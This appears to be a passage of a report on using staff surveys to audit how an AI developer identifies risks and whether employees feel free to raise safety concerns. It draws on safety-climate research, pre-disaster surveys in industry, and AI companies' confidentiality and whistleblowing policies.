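If all 40 safety staff answered, the 30% figure is exact for what they said that week, without an interval. The interval helps the auditor judge whether the result reflects something lasting about safety work at Tarnwell or the moods of a few people. Here even the top of the interval is far below the figure for the rest of the company. For the team of ten, the interval is so wide that the auditor could not tell whether the team differs from the company average.

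Non-response can matter more than chance in a small group. Suppose only 28 of the 40 safety staff answer, and eight of them answer favourably. Even if all 12 who didn't answer would have done so favourably, the share would be 20 in 40, or 50%. Provided the people who answered told the truth, the auditor can report that no more than half of the safety staff feel free to raise concerns, even though the survey is incomplete.

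### Small groups and anonymity

The more finely an auditor divides the results, the easier it becomes to work out who said what. The Clinical Excellence Commission requires at least eight respondents for any group that a hospital reports separately. For teams of fewer than eight people, it recommends a facilitated discussion instead of the questionnaire. In their research, Sorra and Dyer dropped only units with fewer than three respondents. Three would be too few for a report to managers, because any two members of the group who shared their answers could work out the third person's.

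At a company like Tarnwell, a minimum of eight answers per team can hide the teams that an auditor of risk identification would most like to see. With a 70% response rate, a team needs about 12 members to produce eight answers. If the 40 safety staff work in five teams of eight, the auditor can report a team separately only if every member answers.

Even a strict minimum group size does not guarantee anonymity, because readers can subtract one result from another. Suppose Tarnwell publishes that 12 of its 40 safety staff gave a favourable answer, and also publishes results for two safety teams with 34 members between them, 12 of whom answered favourably. Anyone can work out that the remaining six people all gave unfavourable answers. Before releasing any table, the auditor has to check what readers could learn by combining it with the others. Breaking down results by team, seniority and length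 of service together can also identify individuals, because a team may have only one senior person who joined last year.

The best compromise is probably for an outside auditor to keep the individual answers and give management results only for larger groups. The auditor can still use a worrying answer from a team of six to decide whom to interview or which records to read. If the records confirm the problem, the auditor can base the finding on them and leave the six answers out of the report. Staff must know about this arrangement in advance and believe it will hold. Merging teams' results is another option, but the teams should do similar work. Adding six safety researchers to a sales department of 60 would protect the researchers' anonymity, but the sales staff's answers would drown out theirs.

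### Comparing one firm with another

A score of 82% is hard to interpret on its own, so survey bodies offer results from other organisations as benchmarks. In a sample report from AHRQ, a hospital averages 65% favourable answers across the survey's dimensions, compared with 71% for the hospitals in AHRQ's database. Those hospitals choose to submit their results, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* warns that they do not represent all US hospitals.

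A difference of six points could come from the mix of staff alone. AHRQ's *2022 SOPS Hospital 2.0 Database Report Appendixes* (2022) give an average of 75% favourable answers in rehabilitation units and 62% in telemetry (heart-monitoring) units. If 80% of a hospital's respondents worked in rehabilitation and 20% in telemetry, its score would be about 72%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 65%, even if neither unit's climate had changed. An AI developer with a large sales force could score differently from a small research company for the same reason. The auditor should therefore compare safety staff with safety staff and engineers with engineers.

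A benchmark also shows only what is normal. AONL reports that in the 2024 hospital results, 64% of respondents said leaders treat staff fairly after mistakes and focus on learning from them. A hospital could match that average even though more than a third of its respondents did not say this. If several AI developers used the same questionnaire and all did badly on looking for unfamiliar dangers, a developer with an average score would still be bad at it.

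### Comparing one year with another

Repeating a survey avoids some of these problems because the firm is compared with its own earlier results, but only if the questions stay the same. A hospital that moved to the new version of the US survey, which tends to give higher scores, might have mistaken the effect of the new wording for a real improvement. The Clinical Excellence Commission prevents such changes by locking the questions in the online survey it provides. If Tarnwell has to reword an item, it can give the old version to a random half of its staff and the new version to the other half for one year, then use the difference in scores to adjust later results.

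Timing can also affect results. The commission advises hospitals not to run the survey during busy periods or when staff are rotating between posts. At Tarnwell, a survey in the week before a major launch might measure exhaustion, so the auditor should pick an ordinary month and use the same one every year.

Turnover is harder to deal with. Suppose Tarnwell's score rises from 82% to 84% in a year when 200 of its 1,000 staff leave and 200 people join. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone employed at the time of each survey answers it.

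| Group | Favourable in the first year | Favourable in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 800 people who stayed | 720 (90%) | 660 (82.5%) |
| 200 people who left | 100 (50%) | – |
| 200 people who joined | – | 180 (90%) |
| Whole company | 820 (82%) | 840 (84%) |

The overall score rose slightly because critics left and hopeful newcomers replaced them. Among people who were there for both surveys, it fell by 7.5 points, but an auditor who saw only the overall score would report an improvement.

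Asking people how long they have worked at the company would show whether newcomers are more favourable, but not whether longer-serving staff have changed their minds. That requires linking each person's answers across the two years. An outside survey firm can do this with a confidential code, though it makes the survey somewhat less anonymous. Alternatively, the auditor can interview people who have left, who may also remember most clearly the doubts that led to no action.

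### The gap between managers and staff

Comparing the answers of people at different levels of the same firm may be most revealing. In 2023, the health-care survey company Press Ganey questioned more than a million employees of 200 US health systems. *How 13 roles rate their hospital's safety culture*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, reports that senior managers had the most favourable view of safety culture and security workers the least favourable.

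AHRQ's figures for different work areas show how large such differences can be.

| What respondents rated | Administration and management | Adult intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Management support for patient safety (average of three items) | 80% | 49% |
| Management's actions show that patient safety is a top priority | 90% | 60% |
| Management seems interested in patient safety only after an adverse event (share who disagreed) | 65% | 36% |

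The last row is the most relevant to risk identification, because it concerns whether managers pay attention before harm occurs. The categories group staff by work area rather than rank. The first category includes finance, human resources and computing staff as well as managers, so the figures do not directly measure the gap between managers and the people they manage.

An auditor should measure that gap because managers decide how much effort goes into looking for new risks, and they act on what they believe. If Tarnwell's executives think doubts reach them quickly while most engineers say doubts get no reply, the executives have no reason to fix anything. The company's average would barely show the disagreement because there are so few executives. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing found this kind of disconnect between senior management and other staff.

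Using the gap also reduces distortion in the scores. If staff at one firm tend to answer generously, or an item is worded so that it is easy to agree with, both groups' scores rise, and subtracting one from the other removes part of the distortion. The rest may remain because managers have more reason than most to present the firm well.

A gap between executives' and engineers' scores may only reflect poor communication, since executives may know of safety work that engineers never see. A small gap is not always good news, because managers and staff may be equally complacent. The auditor should publish both scores and the difference, and use items that both groups can judge, such as whether people get a reply when they raise a risk. "My manager listens to me" would not work, because an engineer and an executive would be rating different managers.

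If Tarnwell has only ten executives, each one accounts for ten percentage points of the group's score, and two or three refusals to answer could change it substantially. The auditor would do better to interview all ten and ask each about the last doubt that reached them from more junior staff and what they did about it.

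## How well survey scores predict accidents

A survey score is useful to an auditor only if it is related to danger. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing scores with injuries, which are common enough to count. They usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. In this section, a negative correlation means workplaces with better scores had fewer accidents, and zero means scores and accidents had no straight-line relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in accidents that goes along with variation in scores.

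### Workplace injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of earlier studies. For individuals, the average correlation between a worker's view of the safety climate and accidents or injuries was −0.14, across 27 samples with 27,639 people. For groups, such as work teams or whole plants, it was −0.39, though from only 13 samples with 421 groups. Climate therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in accidents or injuries between individuals and 15% between groups.

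Luck largely decides whether a particular worker gets hurt in a given year, but it has less effect on a group's total, and averaging the group's answers smooths out personal quirks. Both figures are adjusted upward for imprecise measurement. An auditor working with real scores should expect results closer to the uncorrected averages of −0.11 and −0.34.

Most of these studies measured climate and accidents at about the same time, and many counted accidents that had happened before the survey. This makes it hard to tell which influenced the other. A poor climate may lead to injuries, but seeing a colleague get hurt may also make people think worse of how their employer handles safety.

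Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, dealt with this by separating studies according to which came first.

| Order of events | Compared | Samples | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey first, injuries later | 448 groups | 11 | −0.24 |
| Injuries first, survey later | 251 groups | 10 | −0.29 |
| Injuries first, survey later | 16,011 individuals | 32 | −0.16 |

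Past injuries predicted a group's safety climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries. The difference is too small to be conclusive, and an earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke, which combined individual and group data, found the opposite. Climate and injuries probably influence each other. A low climate score could therefore predict future injuries or reflect past ones, so the auditor should check the accident record before deciding which.

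A correlation of −0.24 is a weak guide to any one workplace. If scores and injury rates both followed a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 groups with below-average scores would go on to have above-average injury rates, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The correlation also varied widely between settings. Beus and colleagues estimated that in most settings it would lie between −0.65 and 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate might not go with fewer injuries.

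Scores seem to go out of date, too. The longer researchers counted injuries after a survey, the weaker the relationship between scores and injuries became. The average count lasted about nine months. This result is fragile because it rests on only 11 samples, but it makes sense. Managers leave and work changes, which is a reason for auditors not to rely on a two-year-old survey.

Staff ratings of management's commitment to safety were the most dependable predictor in the questionnaires. Their correlation with later injuries was −0.30, and they were the only measure for which the estimated range across settings excluded zero. Higher scores for safety communication and for procedures were associated with slightly more injuries later (0.19 for each), but only four samples covered them and the true correlation could easily be zero.

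### Chemical releases and reactor shutdowns

Most injuries in these studies were things such as cuts and falls. An auditor who cares about severe harm will learn more from industries where a failure can hurt many people at once.

In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) studied a multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals. They matched the answers of 7,728 staff at 62 sites with each site's record of spills, fires and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after. A few of the survey's 12 items were adapted from earlier questionnaires, including one that the Baker Panel used at BP's US refineries.

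Payne and colleagues reported 96 correlations for spills and other environmental incidents. Seven were statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time if there were no relationship. Chance alone would produce about five significant results out of 96. But all seven had the expected sign and came from just three items, on housekeeping, backlogs and whether people fix problems promptly. Sites that staff rated as tidier had fewer of the more serious releases in the following year, with a correlation of −0.42.

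The item closest to risk identification was a poor predictor. It stated that people in the respondent's work area always pause to check for hazards before they start a job, and its correlations with the four types of environmental incident in the following year ranged from −0.03 to 0.04. Staff at nearly every site agreed with it, so scores differed little between sites, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Housekeeping may have been a better predictor because untidiness is easy to see.

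*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) covered almost the whole US nuclear power industry. In the summer of 2010, the researchers surveyed a random sample of staff at 63 sites and received 2,876 usable responses, about 46 per site. The final questionnaire had 60 items in nine groups. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in the same year and the next. The table shows seven of these measures.

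| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that may reflect wider problems | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
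| Industrial accident rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, whereas chance would produce about one. This is better evidence than the chemical study's, partly because an average of 60 items is more reliable than a single item.

The results for 2010 are open to the same doubt as the injury studies, because some of that year's events happened before the survey. The 2011 events all came after it, but a plant with many shutdowns in one year may well have many in the next, and the correlations don't show whether survey scores predicted anything that the plant's own record would not have. Morrow and colleagues warn that a single survey cannot establish cause and effect.

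"Questioning attitude" is the most interesting of the nine groups of items for an auditor of risk identification, because it includes whether staff promptly identify and report conditions that could affect nuclear safety. Sites with lower scores on it had more concerns reported to the regulator in the following year (−0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that staff who take a concern to the regulator may have lost confidence in the plant's own handling of problems. If that is right, the items give some indication of whether the organisation deals with the doubts its staff raise.

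Items about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns," were of little use. The average answer was 6.54 out of 7, and the scores were unrelated to most of the performance measures. At Tarnwell, too, nearly everyone would agree that raising risks is part of their job, so the auditor should ask what colleagues and managers do.

### Medication errors and falls in hospitals

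The Safety Organizing Scale contains more forward-looking items than most questionnaires. In their original study of 125 nursing units, Vogus and Sutcliffe obtained data on medication errors and patient falls from 94 units. Units with higher scores reported fewer of both over the next six months.

A second analysis, Vogus and Sutcliffe's *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (2007), gives more detail on medication errors in 78 units. It used the same health system and survey period as the first, so it is not an independent confirmation. Before any adjustment, the correlation between a unit's score and its reported errors was −0.18 and not significant. But larger units reported many more errors. Once Vogus and Sutcliffe allowed for size, staffing and several other differences, a unit scoring one point higher on the seven-point scale had about 29% fewer reported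 errors, with a plausible range of 8% to 46%.

Most units scored close to one another, so a full point is a big difference. A more typical gap of 0.35 points corresponds to about 11% fewer error reports. The average unit reported 12 errors in six months, so 11% is roughly one error.

Fewer reports could mean that nurses kept quiet about errors, since hospital systems may capture only a small fraction of them. In the same analysis, units whose nurses trusted their manager more had *more* reported errors, which would make sense if trust encourages reporting. Vogus and Sutcliffe argue that fewer reports do reflect fewer errors, because nurse managers gave worse safety ratings to units with many reports, and high-scoring units also had fewer falls. They are probably right that the scale measures something real, but wrong doses and falls are familiar harms, so the study can't show whether a high-scoring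 unit would notice an unfamiliar one.

### Three surveys taken before disasters

In three well-known cases, an organisation surveyed its staff shortly before a disaster or near-disaster. In two of them, the answers should have worried whoever read them.

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. After fatal accidents in 2004, the refinery's manager had hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to study the site's safety culture. Telos surveyed more than 1,000 workers and held interviews. Its report reached the site's managers in January 2005, two months before the explosion.

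According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation report, workers told Telos that the site rewarded production and keeping to budget before anything else, and Telos reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Managers acknowledged the danger in a March 2005 safety plan, which listed the possibility that someone would be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months. But the board concluded that warning signs had existed for several years and that company officials had not intervened effectively. The survey gave managers good reason to expect a disaster, but it did not identify which unit would explode, and they had only two months to correct years of neglect.

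Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships and rigs, surveyed and interviewed crew on the **Deepwater Horizon** drilling rig from 12 to 16 March 2010. Transocean, the rig's owner, had commissioned the work as part of a wider study of its offices and rigs. Five weeks later, on 20 April, a blowout and explosion on the rig killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in US history.

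The national commission that investigated the spill summarised the survey in its 2011 report. Lloyd's Register had judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Yet 46% of the crew surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% said there were not always enough people to do the work safely. A manager who read only the overall verdict would have missed both results. *The New York Times* made the findings public three months after the disaster.

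Lloyd's Register also wrote that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know", and that they probably believed they were aware of every hazard when they were not. A rating scale could not have shown this, because a crew member who is unaware of a hazard will honestly report being well informed. An outsider who knew the work had to compare what crews believed with the dangers they faced.

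In November 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well on Snorre A, a North Sea platform. Gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite. Most of the staff left by helicopter, but about 35 people stayed. They restored the main power, breaking several safety rules, and pumped in drilling mud until the well was under control (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008).

Researchers surveyed the platform's safety culture the year before the blowout, and the favourable answers gave Statoil no reason to look for the problems investigators later found. Antonsen (2009), in *Assessing safety culture*, compared the answers with two investigations of the blowout and found that they gave very different pictures of the platform. The investigators described staff who did not follow procedures, poor risk assessments and managers who were not involved enough. Wackers and Coeckelbergh similarly blame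 a culture of optimising business performance that had spread to safety-critical work.

The contrast may be somewhat overstated. Investigators knew that a blowout had occurred, and people tend to find more faults when they know the outcome. Conditions on the platform could also have changed after the survey. Even so, the faults were basic enough that a good assessment should have found some of them a year earlier.

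An auditor can't use these cases to estimate how often surveys warn of accidents. People remember the cases because a disaster happened or nearly happened. Nobody has counted the sites where staff were just as frightened as at Texas City but no explosion occurred.

### Why the results may not apply to catastrophes

Catastrophes are too rare for the kind of study described above. Payne and colleagues left out the most severe category, which included damage of more than $150,000, because even a company with dozens of chemical sites had too few such incidents to analyse. If one nuclear plant in 1,000 had a catastrophe each year, researchers following 63 plants would wait about 16 years, on average, to see one. They would need to see many more before they could compare plants with good scores to plants with bad ones.

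Even a strong relationship would have limited use for prediction. Suppose that a fifth of plants have a poor climate and that this triples their risk. Each of these plants would have about a one in 470 chance of a catastrophe each year, compared with one in 1,400 for the rest. Inspecting them more closely would be sensible, but more than 99% of them would get through the year safely, and their managers could say that the warning had been wrong.

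Beus and colleagues found tentative evidence that prediction gets worse as harm gets more serious. The average correlation between climate and later injuries was −0.08 in studies that counted only injuries needing more than first aid, compared with −0.24 in studies that included minor ones. The −0.08 figure comes from only two samples with 50 groups, so the difference may be due to chance.

Severe accidents can also have different causes from minor ones. A worker who wears gloves and holds the handrail avoids many small injuries, but neither habit prevents an explosion caused by bad design or neglected maintenance. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP had relied on Texas City's low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety, and that this had concealed the danger of a major accident. The nuclear results fit this pattern, since sites with better overall scores had fewer emergency shutdowns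 but not significantly fewer industrial accidents.

Past accidents influence survey answers, which creates a particular problem for AI developers. People who have seen an injury may rate safety poorly, and Tarnwell's staff may rate it highly just because the company has never had a catastrophe. Their good scores would then reflect the absence of past catastrophes, but the company's next model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

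Another difficulty is shared-method bias, which arises when the same people provide both measures being compared. A cheerful person, for example, may rate the climate highly and also claim to work safely. Christian and colleagues found a much stronger correlation between climate and safe behaviour (0.49 for individuals) than between climate and accidents, but in 30 of the 31 samples the workers had rated their own behaviour. The injury results are less vulnerable to this bias. For groups, climate correlated more strongly with official accident records (−0.42) than with accidents that workers reported themselves (−0.21), although only two samples used self-reports. An auditor at Tarnwell would have few accidents to compare with the scores and might be tempted to test them against other survey questions instead, where the bias is most likely to mislead.

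Whether this evidence applies to new sources of risk depends partly on whether anyone at the firm already knows about them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people usually knew of the hazards behind major disasters but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They cite the *Challenger* space shuttle, where some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a seal might fail, and they see similar conditions in AI development, including constant rush and a dislike of bad news. Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. But if Kroll and colleagues are broadly right, somebody at the firm already knows about many of the dangers missing from its risk register, and a survey can help show whether that person would speak up. A survey helps much less with dangers that nobody at the firm has thought of.

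### Can a questionnaire measure culture?

Some researchers think the more basic reason surveys fail is that culture consists largely of assumptions people never put into words. On this view, staff on Snorre A described the platform as they saw it, but they had stopped noticing the habits that later alarmed investigators.

Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, reports a similar mismatch between questionnaire and interview results at Norway's national rail administration in 2010. Rolfsen concludes that a questionnaire alone is not enough. An auditor with only the questionnaire would have missed the mismatch, though it doesn't prove that the interviews were right.

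Some scales may not measure what their names suggest. In *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States report that a specialised "safety culture" scale failed to distinguish between groups at a nuclear plant, although they had expected the groups to differ. Morrow and colleagues did find clear differences between plants with their own questionnaire, so the Brookhaven result is a reason to test each scale before using it rather than to reject them all.

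A separate objection is to treating culture as a tool that managers can measure and adjust. Norway's petroleum regulations have referred to a health, safety and environment culture since 2001. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) argues that when investigators blame an accident on "poor culture", they may stop looking for its causes too early. The label may also have encouraged Norwegian companies to focus on making staff follow rules. That would do little to improve weak risk identification, because no rules exist yet for dangers that nobody has recognised.

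The rail administration's experience supports this objection. Rolfsen found that it worked hard to act on the 2010 results, but that its measures suffered from the same organisational weaknesses they were meant to correct. He advised it to understand the values and assumptions behind everyday practice before taking more specific action.

These are good arguments against certifying a firm's culture from a survey score. Morrow and colleagues accept much of the criticism, writing that a survey is only one possible indicator and that no established threshold separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one. But an auditor can use a survey without measuring culture. If 70% of Tarnwell's safety staff don't say they feel free to raise concerns, that is worth investigating whatever the explanation. At Texas City and on Deepwater Horizon, the survey answers would have shown an auditor where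 to start.

Snorre A shows why the auditor should not investigate only the teams with low scores. At Tarnwell, the auditor could read the messages and review notes of the three lowest-scoring teams and of three teams picked at random from those with good scores. If doubts go unanswered just as often in the teams with good scores, the survey is a poor guide to how Tarnwell handles risk, and the auditor should give its good results little weight.

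## Why staff may not say what they know

Suppose 95% of Tarnwell's staff answer no when a survey asks whether they know of a serious risk missing from the register. The register may be nearly complete. The same result could also have four less comfortable explanations:

- **Fear:** people know of a missing risk but worry about what will happen to them if they say so.
- **Futility:** they know of one but think that reporting it would change nothing.
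- **Answers meant to please:** they say what they think a manager or the auditor wants to hear.
- **A shared blind spot:** nobody knows of the risk, because everyone makes the same assumption.

Anonymity can reduce fear and the wish to please. It does little about futility and nothing about a blind spot.

### Fear

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about possible problems. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries to find out how they saw those forces. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. About a third felt unable to speak about problems with how the organisation worked or to suggest improvements.

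| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 who gave it |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They might lose their job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| It would hurt someone else | 20% |

The differences are small (25% is ten people and 22.5% is nine), so the order means little. But people mentioned their reputation and relationships at least as often as formal punishment. Milliken and her colleagues suggest that someone with a reputation as a troublemaker loses colleagues' trust, then their cooperation, and finally the ability to do the job well. A ban on retaliation can stop a manager from firing that person, but it can't make colleagues cooperate with them.

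The 85% comes from volunteers in part-time MBA classes who knew the study was about speaking up, so it is not an estimate for employees in general. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* cites a larger survey of 845 line managers, reported in the magazine *Industry Week*. Only 29% of the first-level supervisors in that survey thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

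Some people keep quiet without feeling afraid. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied people's unexamined beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. After interviews at a large corporation, they developed survey measures of five such beliefs. The measures helped explain silence at work beyond what other factors explained. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes their finding that sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". An employee who feels this way could honestly answer no if a survey asked, "Are you afraid to speak up?"

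*Implicit voice theories* (From the pages, 2012), a reader's summary, lists five beliefs about speaking up at work. One is that people need solid data or a solution before they speak. This belief could be especially harmful to risk identification, because a new source of risk seldom comes with data. A Tarnwell engineer who holds it may wait for proof and get it only when an accident happens. Other beliefs on the list are that one should not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, writes that employees absorb such beliefs from dealing with authority over time, so new recruits may bring them from earlier jobs.

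Detert and Treviño held 89 interviews in four units of a large technology company. They chose units that had scored high or low on the company's own "speak up" survey. According to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, leaders two to five levels above an employee affected whether people spoke up, as well as the immediate boss. A survey that asks only about "my manager" would miss the influence of these more senior leaders.

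### Contracts and company shares

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outsider could check whether an AI developer follows its own published safety policy. It treats self-censorship as a significant limitation of such reviews and attributes it to three kinds of causes.

The psychological causes of silence are fear of retaliation from managers or peers and the belief that disclosure will not lead to change. The organisational causes include good pay and an unspoken "code of silence". Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and point out that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. The legal causes include confidentiality agreements, which may leave staff unsure whether they can talk to a reviewer.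 Candour can also create liability for the company, because a review showing that it knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly could help someone prove negligence in court.

Employees who own shares in the company have a motive to stay silent that anonymity cannot remove. Suppose a Tarnwell engineer owns shares worth $1 million, and news of a serious flaw would cut the share price by a tenth. The engineer would lose $100,000 whether or not anyone learned who reported the flaw. Keeping the individual findings out of the public report would weaken this motive, but investors and the public would then learn less from the audit.

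Homewood and colleagues also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about compliance problems they have not shared with senior management.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that was probably worth millions of dollars.

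OpenAI backed down within days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company told former employees it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It released them from their promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual, and said it would remove the wording from its exit papers. Whistleblowers still complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive. That August, US senator Grassley (2024) wrote to ask OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictive terms.

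According to OpenAI (2026), the company opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, a month before its exit terms became public. An auditor who checked only whether staff could report concerns anonymously would have found no problem. The exit terms bound former employees, so an auditor should read those terms before relying on interviews with people who have left.

OpenAI has since published its internal policy on raising concerns, first in October 2024 and then in a longer version in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) prohibits retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and says staff can go to outside authorities without telling the company first. Its examples of safety concerns include "emerging risk from new model capabilities", which is close to what this kind of audit looks for. Current and former employees must still keep trade secrets confidential, except in legally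 protected disclosures.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its earlier policy for raising concerns. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judges that the new policy significantly or partly addresses eight of them and is the most comprehensive from any frontier AI developer. But AIWI found no wording that makes the promise of protection legally binding beyond what statutes already require, and no way for an employee to appeal.

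What staff see happen to colleagues can also weaken a policy's effect. In October 2026 three people whom OpenAI had just fired said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the firings are likely to make other staff more reluctant to speak up. Morrison and Milliken give the example of an employee who dissents and then misses a promotion. Colleagues conclude that the dissent was the cause, whether or not it was, and the story spreads.

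The dispute also concerned contact with outsiders, a group that includes auditors. Wilkins (2026) reported in November, in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, that staff at Google DeepMind's London offices, too, were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say. Before the first interview, Tarnwell's auditor should get the company to state in writing that its confidentiality agreements allow staff to answer the auditor's questions, and should send that statement to everyone.

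### Futility

Some staff keep quiet because they expect that speaking up will change nothing. Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 people, of whom a quarter gave futility as a reason for silence and a fifth believed that their managers would not respond to any concern. One interviewee, describing managers who did not seem to hear, asked, "How hard do you push?" Another said that his colleagues all knew that a system did not work, but "nobody in Texas is responding".

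According to Morrison and Milliken, staff who see management ignore a few suggestions may decide that it ignores all of them, and stop making them. Managers may then take the silence for agreement and see no reason to start responding. A survey can make this worse. If Tarnwell asks its staff about missing risks every year and never tells them what it did with the answers, some will stop answering and others will stop thinking about the question.

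Better anonymity would not help staff who keep quiet because they think nothing would change, so the auditor needs to separate them from staff who are afraid. Two survey items can do this: "In the past year I kept quiet about a risk because I feared the consequences" and "In the past year I kept quiet about a risk because I thought nothing would change." The auditor can then check the records to see whether speaking up changes anything. If staff raised 40 doubts in writing last year and 31 got no reply, the pessimists are right, and the company has to fix its replies before it can expect better survey answers.

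OpenAI's policy commits it to acknowledging reports of misconduct within two business days and, in most cases, giving an update within 30 days. The section on AI safety concerns does not include those deadlines. OpenAI promises only to tell the person who raised the concern when the review has finished. An employee with an unproven worry about a new model could therefore wait longer for an answer than one who reports expenses fraud.

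### Answers meant to please

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good, can be strong even when nobody applies pressure. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders et al., 2005) reviewed six studies in which researchers knew the truth about each person. On average, 49% of the answers to ordinary questions about sensitive matters were false.

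Some questions about safety strongly invite one answer, as the items on personal responsibility did in the US nuclear survey. At Tarnwell, few engineers would admit that they ignore model behaviour they cannot explain. The auditor will get more honest answers by asking how often the team had time to investigate such behaviour, because that wording gives people an acceptable way to report a failure.

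Managers can also coach their staff. In 2008, staff at Kingston University in London were recorded urging psychology students to inflate their answers to the National Student Survey, which newspapers use in their university rankings. They argued that a low ranking would make employers think less of the students' degrees. England's higher education funding council removed the department from that year's results. The students also stood to gain from a good score, so the staff had little need to threaten them.

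Employees who own shares are in a similar position if a customer, an insurer or a regulator will see the result. Managers have a further reason to coach staff if their own bonuses depend on the score. Homewood and colleagues suggest bonuses for compliance, and penalties for noncompliance, as one remedy for self-censorship. That could work where someone checks compliance independently, but if the company judges compliance by what staff report, the bonuses reward them for reporting less.

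If a manager coaches a team to tick 6 or 7, the team's answers will have a high average and strong agreement, so the usual statistics will make them look more trustworthy. The auditor should be suspicious if attitude scores jump within a year while the number of risks that people raise in writing stays the same. Asking "Has anyone suggested how you should answer this survey?" also helps, because a manager who coached 30 people can hide it only if all 30 deny it.

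The best protection is to remove the reward for high scores. Tarnwell could leave survey scores out of bonuses, and the auditor could refuse to base the company's certification on a score. The auditor can also keep new items secret until the survey opens.

### Keeping names apart from answers

Homewood and colleagues recommend countering self-censorship in general with anonymous surveys and reporting systems, private interviews that staff can believe are anonymous, and strong protection for whistleblowers. They also want managers to explain what confidentiality agreements cover and what staff should tell reviewers. These measures depend on staff trusting them. In a June 2024 open letter, AI company employees asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach boards and regulators, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

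Staff can't easily verify an employer's promise of confidentiality. An outside host can run the survey so that the employer never holds individual answers. Tarnwell would give the host a list of staff, and the host would send each person a single-use code. When somebody answers, the host marks the code as used in one file and stores the answers in another, without the person's name, the code or the exact time. The host can use the first file to remind people who haven't answered.

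A survey is anonymous in the strict sense only if nobody can link staff to their answers. If the survey host keeps a key that connects staff to their answers, for example to follow the same people from year to year, the survey is only confidential, because somebody could still make the link and a court might order it. The auditor should tell staff whether the survey is anonymous or confidential.

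Small details can compromise a survey's confidentiality. A company laptop may log the pages its user visits, and a comment about an unusual test can identify the only person who ran it. Staff should be able to answer on their own devices, and the survey host should remove identifying details before the auditor shares any comments with managers.

An open survey has the opposite problem, because the host must check that respondents work where they say they do. AIWI, which surveys AI insiders about barriers to speaking up, checks respondents using its recruitment channels, data on how they move through the form, and trivial questions that only an insider could answer. At a single company, the staff list makes most of those checks unnecessary.

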